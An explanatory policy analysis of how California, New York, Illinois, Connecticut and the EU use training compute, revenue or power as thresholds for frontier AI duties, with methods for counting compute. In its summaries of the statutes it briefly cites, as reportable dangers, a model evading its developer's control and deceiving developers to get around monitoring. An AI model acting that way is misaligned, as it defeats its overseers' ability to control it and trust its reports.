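# Facility power, training compute or revenue as triggers for AI obligations

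## What a regulatory trigger is and what it can measure

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that impose safety duties on developers of the most advanced AI models. The duties include publishing a safety plan, reporting serious incidents and, in Illinois, paying for an independent audit. Most people who build software with AI could not cause a disaster, even deliberately, and legislators do not want to burden them with paperwork. So each law needs a trigger, which is a legal test for whether an obligation applies.

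A trigger could be based on the electrical power of a data center, the amount of computation used to train a model, or the revenue of the company behind the model. Each is a measurable proxy for a danger that is much harder to measure.

A trigger set at a number is a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The regulator compares a quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to those above it than to those below. One of the report's examples is the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages, overtime and record-keeping, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from some of its duties.

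The labor law is old and familiar, but its threshold is less simple than it looks. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #14* (2009) confirms the $500,000 figure but lists other ways to fall under the law. Hospitals, schools and government agencies are covered whatever their sales. So is an individual employee of a tiny firm whose work regularly crosses state lines, and regular phone calls to another state are enough. The Department's *Fair Labor Standards Act Advisor*, an online questionnaire, has a page for employers who cannot tell whether they meet the threshold. It suggests they may not know which operations to combine into one enterprise, or what counts as sales. A threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations in a data center is unlikely to be easier to apply than one based on a small business's sales.

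Bommasani and colleagues also point out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold sets a single cutoff. A firm with $499,000 in sales treats its workers much like a firm with $501,000. Any numerical threshold is somewhat arbitrary at the edge, but it gives people a rule they can apply without a hearing.

### Site, model and company

A regulatory trigger can apply to a site, a product or a company. Under one Clean Air Act program, a chemical plant needs a permit if it emits, or could emit, 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The federal limit for lead in the accessible parts of children's products is 100 parts per million. The Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. All three examples are in the California Report. In AI, the site is the data center, the product is the model and the company is the developer.

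The choice between power, training compute and revenue matters a great deal in AI because different companies can own the data center, train the model and sell it. It would hardly matter if one firm did all three. Suppose company A builds a data center and rents it for four months to company B, a start-up with no sales yet. B trains a model there and licenses it to company C, which sells it to the public. A test based on electrical power would cover A's building, although A may know nothing about the model. A test based on training compute would cover B's model. A test based on revenue would probably cover C, which did not train the model.

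Real arrangements are already as tangled as this invented one. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to rent more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity at Colossus 1, a Memphis data center owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). The deal covered the whole site. SpaceX had bought xAI, which makes the competing Grok models, in February, as Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* notes, so Anthropic's landlord is the parent company of a rival. One important difference from the invented case is that Anthropic uses the site for inference, which means running finished models, and not for training new ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

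Renting data centers is also common for Anthropic. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) describes a group of planned US sites that the investment firms Macquarie and GIC will own and Anthropic will rent. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The lease figure covers many years and the spending figure only six months, so the ratio between them means little. Still, if a law put its duties on the owners of data centers, those duties would in Anthropic's case fall mostly on its landlords.

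### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one operation every second, they would need about 400 million years to reach 10^26, the threshold in the state laws.

FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is the speed of a chip or cluster. It relates to FLOP as speed relates to distance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of a few years ago, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, about 10,000 of these chips would need a year to reach 10^26 FLOP.

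That calculation assumes every chip runs at full speed the whole time, but in practice chips spend some of that time waiting for data and for each other. Utilisation is the share of maximum speed that a real training run achieves. At 40 percent utilisation, the same job takes about 25,000 chips to finish in the same time.

People often confuse total training compute with computing speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, spells out FLOPs as operations "per second" in a passage about training totals. This mistake would be serious in a legal text, because limits on the two quantities restrict different things. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates proposals for international AI agreements and lists total and speed limits separately. Two of the proposals, Miotti's and Aguirre's, would forbid training above 10^27 FLOP and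 also cap computing speed. Miotti's cap is 10^19 FLOP/s, and a cluster running at that speed would need more than three years to reach the forbidden total. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher, so a cluster could reach the total in under four months.

A megawatt is a million watts. Like FLOP/s, it is a rate, so a power figure alone doesn't give a total. An average American home draws a little over one kilowatt across the year, so a megawatt supplies roughly 800 homes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, estimates that the computing equipment at Colossus 1 draws 340 megawatts, enough for more than 250,000 homes.

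Gross revenue is everything a company takes in before it subtracts any costs, so a company can have high revenue and still lose money. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #27* (2008) calls it the "gross annual dollar volume of sales made or business done". About two million people paying $20 a month bring in $500 million a year, which is the revenue threshold in the state laws.

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about one resident in ten. A monthly user is someone who uses the service at least once in a month.

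### What legislators want to catch

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, contains the definition that other states have copied. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. The first is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The second is more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it, and property includes intangible property. Either must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

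- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes harm from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

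Earlier bills set the casualty threshold at 100. According to CSIS, California cut it to 50, and New York and Illinois followed. CSIS describes the threshold as a number of deaths, but serious injuries count equally, which makes it much easier to reach. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that went forward for final passage repeats California's definition almost word for word, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the three states as sharing one template. The EU's list of serious incidents, as CSIS summarizes it, also includes violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment.

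Nobody can tell from inspecting a new model how many people it will injure. The closest thing anyone can examine is catastrophic capability, the model's ability to contribute materially to harm on this scale. Heim and Koessler stress that risk depends not only on capability but also on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can absorb an attack.

In practice, most AI laws base their triggers on inputs, which are even further removed from real-world effects. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), US federal officials in recent years were worried about those effects but set thresholds for training FLOP, cluster size and chip performance because these could be measured.

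California's definition of "catastrophic risk" covers only incidents that involve a "frontier model", which the statute defines by training compute. If a model trained with less compute helped someone release a nerve agent, the danger would not legally be a "catastrophic risk", however many people died. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

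### Two errors and four criteria

A trigger is under-inclusive when it misses something dangerous and over-inclusive when it catches something harmless. Suppose four of twenty models are capable of catastrophe, and a threshold catches five models, three of them dangerous. The law has missed one dangerous model and burdened two harmless ones. If the legislature lowers the threshold, it may catch the fourth dangerous model along with six more harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so to reduce both, the legislature has to choose a quantity that tracks danger more closely.

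How much each error matters depends on what the law requires once the trigger applies. A needless notification takes a developer an afternoon, while a needless ban on release could end a business. Heim and Koessler sensibly conclude that crude proxies should lead only to light, reversible duties, and that heavier duties should wait for better evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also suggests that technically competent regulators could quickly exempt models that the threshold catches by mistake. This corrects only over-inclusion, because a developer whose dangerous model falls below the threshold has no reason to ask the regulator to include it.

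Four criteria make it possible to compare an electricity meter, a count of operations and an income statement.

The most important criterion for a trigger is how well the quantity it measures tracks catastrophic capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk and treats training compute as a less direct one. An indirect proxy can still be useful, but only while it rises with the risk.

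Triggers also differ in how much work they take to measure, including the work of settling what to count. Ideally an outsider could check the figure, though there is some disagreement about which figures allow this. Heim and Koessler favor training compute, because the firm that rents out the chips can confirm their use without seeing the model. Bommasani and colleagues reply, in effect, that outsiders can rerun a test of a model's abilities, whereas checking compute may require someone to monitor the developer's machines. Both are right, because one argument concerns the firm renting out the chips and the other concerns researchers with access to the model. For now regulators mostly rely on figures that developers report themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the common weakness of the compute rules it reviews.

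A third criterion is how easily a company can avoid the trigger. Ideally, a company could reduce the measured quantity only by making its model less dangerous. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute comes close to this at any given moment, since using less of it with the same methods produces a weaker model, while a developer might lower a model's score on a particular test with no real loss of ability. The easiest way to avoid a trigger is to decide privately that it does not apply. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI that left this decision to the regulated companies, and they warn that such a rule may achieve little.

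The last criterion is whether anyone can know the figure before harm is possible. A developer can estimate training compute while still planning the budget. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the danger it describes can begin before the model has any customers or revenue, for instance if someone steals the model or it escapes its developer's control during internal use.

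SB 53 contains a similar list. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it must favor simple tests that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. The list does not include how closely a test tracks danger. The department's task is to keep the definition of a frontier model at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which amounts to assuming that the most advanced models are the ones to worry about.

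The criteria also conflict. The most direct measurements of danger, such as tests of whether a model can plan a cyberattack, tend to be expensive, open to dispute and available only late. The figures a regulator can get early and cheaply describe the inputs to a model and don't show what the resulting model can do.

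## Training compute as a legal trigger

Legislators have used training compute as a trigger more often than any other input. The European Union and four US states use it to decide which models or developers their laws on advanced AI cover. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and the states' is 10^26. Both thresholds date from late 2023.

### Executive Order 14110

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The report covered who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), how the company protected them, and how the model had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a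 thousand times lower. These models are much smaller than chatbots, but they might help someone design a pathogen. The order also set a threshold for computing clusters.

All of these numbers were to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition. It had not finished one when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order's stopgap threshold of 10^26 operations has outlasted the order. According to CSIS, it is still the reference point for most state bills, and it was a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on their own rules for large models at about the same time as the order. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million in compute. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models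 could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

The state laws omit the earlier compute threshold for biological models. They apply only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on a broad data set, produce general output and adapt to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably not meet that definition, however much compute went into it.

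### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats training compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. A general-purpose AI model belongs to the Act's top tier, "with systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51* calls for evaluating those capabilities with technical tools, including benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. The law also presumes that a model has these capabilities if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

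The developer, which the Act calls the provider, can try to rebut the presumption under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*. A company planning a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, for example, has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the compute threshold, which may be months before the model exists. With the notification, it can submit arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. The company carries the burden of proof, and if it fails to persuade the Commission, the model stays in the top tier.

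The Commission can also put a model into the tier when its training compute is below 10^25. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria are in an annex to the Act and include the model's size and the quality of its training data. The developer may ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model that belongs in the tier if the developer fails to report it.

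A model that crosses the training compute threshold enters the top tier, for which CSIS lists four duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity. These add to the technical documentation and copyright policy required for every general-purpose model. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission (2026) explains on its AI Act help site that it had no power to enforce them for the first year, but since August 2, 2026 it can fine a company, demand access to a model for testing, or require its withdrawal from the market. Its AI Office plans to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and to use these powers if those fail. Article 101 of the Act caps the fine at 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

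The threshold is still 10^25 in the AI Act's consolidated text of July 27, 2026. EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but left the threshold alone. The consolidated text marks each passage that the Omnibus added or altered, and there are no such marks in Article 51 or Article 52. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but has not done so.

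That is a little surprising, because the Act's drafters expected the threshold to change. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes it as an "initial threshold" (in the copy put online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) and calls for adjustments as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. Article 51 requires the Commission to make these changes "when necessary", which in practice leaves the Commission to decide when that is.

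### The Commission's 2025 guidelines

The AI Act sets no compute threshold for its lower tier, ordinary general-purpose AI models. The European Commission supplied one in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

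CSIS describes the Commission's guideline as a flat rule for every model of at least 10^23 operations. This omits the condition about what the model can generate and overstates how firm the threshold is. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that a model meeting both conditions would be "indicatively" general-purpose. The guidelines set out how the Commission reads the Act, and a court could read it differently.

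The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Thousands of businesses fine-tune models, meaning that they train them further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, and the Commission did not want to treat each of them as the developer of a new model. A modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the indicative threshold for a significant change as more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The European Commission predicts in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold. That must be right, since few businesses spend close to a third of a large developer's training budget on adapting its model.

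A modifier can test against a third of the original compute only if it knows the original compute, and many will not, because developers often don't disclose it. According to Freshfields, another law firm, a modifier that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it instead uses a third of 10^25 if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it is an ordinary general-purpose model.

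Under the fallback, a modifier can become a provider sooner if it does not know the original model's training compute. Suppose the original model was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. A modifier that knows this becomes a provider when its own work passes 2 × 10^25 operations, but one that does not know becomes a provider at about 3.3 × 10^24, a sixth as much. So when a developer keeps its training compute secret, customers who modify its model can take on obligations they would otherwise avoid.

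According to Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines also treat a smaller or more efficient variant of a general-purpose model as general-purpose.

### Four state laws with one number

California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The EU text mentions only floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point), not integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers).

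SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the finished model is a frontier model although neither stage exceeded the threshold by itself. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) draws developers' attention to this. The statute does not define "material", so a developer close to the threshold has some room to argue about which modifications count.

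New York and Illinois have the same rule in nearly the same words. The EU also counts compute cumulatively, and recital 111 includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which none of the state laws mention.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's presumption. In California, a foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training compute passes 10^26 operations. The law has no procedure for a developer to exempt a model that turns out to be harmless, or for state officials to add a dangerous model that used less compute. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill also covered foundation models below the threshold, but the bill's author removed them to answer opponents. The same amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.

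Law firms disagree about whether New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a cost condition as well as a training compute threshold. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a July briefing from Skadden, states that the act also requires more than $100 million in compute costs. Cooley describes a definition copied almost verbatim from California's, with no cost condition.

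Cooley is right. Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, which had the $100 million condition, in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. She signed the rewrite on March 27, 2026. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the whole earlier article and replaces it. The new definition of a frontier model has the 10^26 figure but no cost condition. The Skadden briefing also gives New York a casualty threshold of 100 people, but the new text sets it at 50. Both errors match the repealed version, so the most likely explanation is that the lawyers consulted the December text.

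As computing gets cheaper, a developer may soon be able to train a model using more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, and New York's law would cover that model.

The rewrite also removed a clause on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Under the December text, a model distilled from a frontier model could itself count as a frontier model. Now a distilled model apparently has to pass 10^26 on its own to qualify. CSIS suggests that legislators wrote the clause with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in mind and may have dropped it because other techniques could also produce small, powerful models. That criticism is fair, but without the clause New York has no way to cover such models.

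Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law uses California's definition of a frontier model and a slightly shortened version of California's definition of a frontier developer.

**Connecticut.** SB 5, enacted in May 2026, is mostly about other subjects, including AI companions and subscriptions, but one section protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes its threshold as identical to the other states'. The number is the same, 10^26, but the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) uses it only to define a frontier *developer*. The section's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a "frontier model" without defining the term. A court would presumably borrow the number from the definition of frontier developer.

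Connecticut's law also applies earliest. It covers anyone doing business in the state who "intends to train" a foundation model with that much compute. California and New York cover a person who has begun training and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. Illinois's law covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model and does not mention intentions.

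These small differences in wording affect companies that adapt other people's models. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with a thousandth of that. The result is probably still a frontier model, but in California and New York the company is probably not a frontier developer, because it has not itself used 10^26 operations. Illinois left out the words that support this reading, so the answer there is less certain. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether they fall under New York's law. The EU's one-third rule is crude, but it gives these companies a number to check.

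### What compute alone requires

All four states have a further category, the large frontier developer, for companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework or paying for Illinois's audit, apply only to these companies.

Several duties in SB 53 apply to every frontier developer, even one with no revenue, so CSIS is wrong to describe the law as covering only models whose developers pass the revenue threshold. CSIS also gives the law's start date as January 2027, which is a year too late.

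In California, New York and Illinois, any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer that already publishes a model card, the document that usually accompanies a new model, can include this information there. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can develop or evaluate it does not count as a release.

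Frontier developers in these three states must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a loss of control over a model, or a theft of its weights, that injures or kills someone. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

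The other duty these three states share bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

California, Illinois and Connecticut also prohibit retaliation against employees who work on safety incidents and warn of a catastrophic danger. New York's legislators removed a similar section from the RAISE Act when they rewrote it. They also exempted New York universities doing academic research and the state's Empire AI consortium. Without the exemption, any of them could have become a frontier developer by training a large enough model.

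| State | In force from | Duties of every frontier developer | Penalty for one below the revenue line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 1, 2026 | Transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; no misleading statements; whistleblower rules | No civil penalty, but employees can sue over retaliation |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no misleading statements | None in the act |
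| Illinois | January 1, 2027 | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no misleading statements; whistleblower rules | None in the act |
| Connecticut | October 1, 2026 | Whistleblower rules | Up to $1,000 per violation |

These laws are weakest on penalties, as the last column shows. In California, New York and Illinois, the sections on civil penalties for failing to publish a report or disclose an incident name only large frontier developers. If a start-up with no sales rents a data center for four months and trains a model there using more than 10^26 operations, it must report a dangerous incident to all three states, but none of the three laws provides a fine if it doesn't. Unless officials can use some other law, the main risk to the start-up is to its reputation. Connecticut requires the least of frontier developers, but it is the only one of the four states where a company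 can face a state penalty under the act based on compute alone, and that penalty is $1,000.

Most of the state laws use training compute to determine who has duties and revenue to determine who can be punished for neglecting them. The EU uses compute for both. A start-up whose model passes 10^25 FLOP has the full set of top-tier duties, and the Commission can fine it up to €15 million for ignoring them, even if it has no revenue.

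The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 have their own definition of catastrophic risk. Unlike the definition in the rest of the law, it covers any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, whatever its training compute. The rules therefore protect a safety engineer at a frontier developer who warns about a smaller model. An engineer with the same worry at a company that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

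### How many models the thresholds cover

The most recent public count seems to be in CSIS's comparison, which uses Epoch AI's estimates. As of May 2026, Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. On these figures, the state definition covers three models, and the EU's presumption, whose threshold is ten times lower, covers about eighteen.

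The EU's lower tier covers far more models. When The Stack reported on the guidelines, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the 10^23 threshold and another 126 that might be above it.

All three models trained with more than 10^26 operations came out in 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order therefore ended before any publicly known model had exceeded its threshold. However, it also applied to planned training, so companies may have had something to report earlier.

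The count of three is almost certainly too low. Developers of the most advanced models rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI has to estimate it from clues such as the number of chips and the length of the training run. A model with too few clues may not make the list. Anthropic's Mythos is not among the three, though CSIS itself recounts how the model, released to a restricted group in April 2026, found thousands of software vulnerabilities and led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Mythos may have needed less than 10^26 operations, but it is more likely missing because too little information is public. The count is also seven months old, and developers have released stronger models since.

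Official figures may eventually replace the estimates. A company that notifies the European Commission must include information showing that its model meets the requirement, and Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. New York and Illinois will publish lists of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, a duty that starts in January 2027. Those lists will name companies, not models, and will omit frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

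The states' transparency reports will be of limited help in learning how much compute a model used. Training compute determines whether a developer must publish a report, but the report does not have to state it. A reader can infer from a published report that the developer probably believes its model passed 10^26 operations. If a developer publishes nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether its model fell below the threshold or the developer ignored the law.

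## Measuring training compute and staying below the line

Developers calculate training compute rather than measuring it directly. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, there is no agreed standard for doing this. The state laws prescribe no method, but in the EU, the European Commission (2025) provides instructions in an annex to its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models.

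### Two ways to count

A developer can estimate training compute from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it trained on, a token being a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens.

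In many large models, only some of the parameters are active for any given token. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, recommend counting only those. (Heim also wrote the 2024 paper with Koessler that has a very similar title. The 2025 study was for the Commission's research center.)

For example, a model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 200 billion × 30 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is well above the EU threshold and about a third of the US one. If the developer then uses 7 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model under the state laws.

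The other way is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their maximum speed and their utilisation. An Nvidia H100, a common chip for AI training, has a maximum speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 of them would need 104 days for the original run in this example and another 203 days for the reinforcement learning.

Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware method. Erben and colleagues put it between 20 and 60 percent for language models, and a developer that has not measured it has to guess. That guess can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. The Commission's annex gives the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At the annex's assumed utilisation of 50 percent, training used just over 10^23 operations, the threshold for a general-purpose model. At 40 percent, the figure would be 8.6 × 10^22, which is below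 the threshold.

The model-based formula leaves out some of the work of processing long texts, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the simple formula's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 operations with the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The gap between model-based and hardware-based estimates is larger. It averaged a factor of 1.4 where developers had published enough information to try both methods, and other research found gaps of up to a factor of two.

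The Commission accepts either method, or any other, if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent and documents its assumptions. That margin is a little tighter than the average gap between the two methods, although a developer with its own logs should be able to estimate more accurately than outsiders working from published figures. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

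The Commission expects the estimate before the main training run starts, because the developer will have reserved the chips by then. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer gives the figure to two significant digits in its notification and explains its method. If the estimate is below 10^25, the developer has to keep tracking the total during training and any later updates, including those after release. The annex has no rule for an estimate that is below 10^25 but has a margin of error that crosses it, such as 9 × 10^24 with a 30 percent margin, where the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25.

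### What goes into the total

Whether a model trained with reinforcement learning counts as a frontier model can depend on which operations the definition of training compute includes. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task and then learns from them. Generating takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning takes about six. So if the model learns from every attempt, generating them uses a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute. In the example above, excluding that quarter (1.75 × 10^25 operations) would reduce the total to 8.85 × 10^25, and the model would not be a frontier model in any of the states.

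The state laws count compute used for "reinforcement learning" without separating generating attempts from learning from them, so the natural reading includes both. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues would also include generation when the attempts depend on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting the learning alone would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation.

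There is more disagreement about synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens of practice problems, and its developer keeps the best trillion to train a successor of the same size. Writing all 10 trillion tokens takes 4 × 10^24 operations, and training on the selected trillion takes 1.2 × 10^24. The Commission would count both, including the work on the nine trillion tokens the developer threw away. Erben and colleagues would leave out the writing. They argue that reusable data is much like data written by people, and that an auditor can't easily tell which model produced it. They admit that this is hard to reconcile with recital 111 of the AI Act, which counts the writing.

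The Commission makes an exception for synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody can reliably distinguish it from other public data. So the developer in the example could apparently take 4 × 10^24 operations off its total by publishing the practice problems. Most companies would not want to give the problems to their competitors, but one that already releases its models openly might not mind.

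Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues count failed experiments and small test runs, because these teach the researchers something but don't contribute directly to the finished model. Compute for safety tests doesn't count either.

Training compute is harder to count for merged models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and combines them into one large model that uses different parts for different tokens. The Commission would count the compute used to train all the weights, which is 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, at 10^25. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way and say that regulators may have to reconsider if it happens. The Commission's rule seems better here, since counting only a tenth of the compute would encourage developers to merge models.

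Neither approach adds up the training compute of models that merely work together. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a system of six openly available language models that read and improve on each other's answers. The system beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a 2024 test of answer quality. None of the six models had crossed the US threshold, and combining them involved no further training.

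### The practical case for compute

Heim and Koessler's case for using training compute as a trigger is mostly practical, and they do not claim that it is a good indicator of how dangerous a model is. A developer can measure it easily and before release, outsiders can check the figure, and it is hard to reduce without making the model less capable.

The calculation takes little effort, because chips are so expensive that any serious developer already tracks how many it uses and for how long. Deciding what to include is harder, as the disputes above show. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method exists but think the details are not critical, because the compute used for leading models grows about fourfold each year. Their reasoning works for a regulator who only wants to know which models are the largest, but it is less useful to a developer with an estimate of 9 × 10^25, for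 whom one decision about synthetic data may determine whether the law applies.

They also wanted to avoid most of these disputes by counting only pre-training, the large initial run. When they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and the most they knew of for a large model was about 14 percent. Their advice works less well now, because a developer that uses twice as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, as in the example, would report only a third of its total. It is hard to know how typical such a developer is. In 2025 Erben and colleagues found that, among companies with models specialized in reasoning, only China's DeepSeek had shared much detail about how it divided its compute.

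Developers can also know the figure early, at least for pre-training. Erben and colleagues think a company would typically be sure of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before the run begins. But the company may decide how much reinforcement learning to do only after seeing the results of pre-training. The developer in the example would know before starting that its model would exceed 10^25, but might not know for months that it would exceed 10^26. A company that trains its model continuously may never decide at any single point how much compute to use.

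Training compute is hard to reduce only while the developer's methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better methods lower the compute needed for a given ability, but they call this natural progress, not circumvention. The distinction makes sense morally, but the state laws don't cover a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, whether its developer was evading them or simply being efficient.

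Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a compute threshold gives companies one more reason to reduce compute, which they already want to do because it is a cost. Companies generally want to grow, so avoiding a threshold based on size would mean giving up something they value. The incentive to reduce compute has mattered less at the frontier than one might expect, because leading developers have tended to spend their savings on still larger models. It is probably strongest for a mid-sized company that expects to land just above the threshold.

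### Ways to stay below

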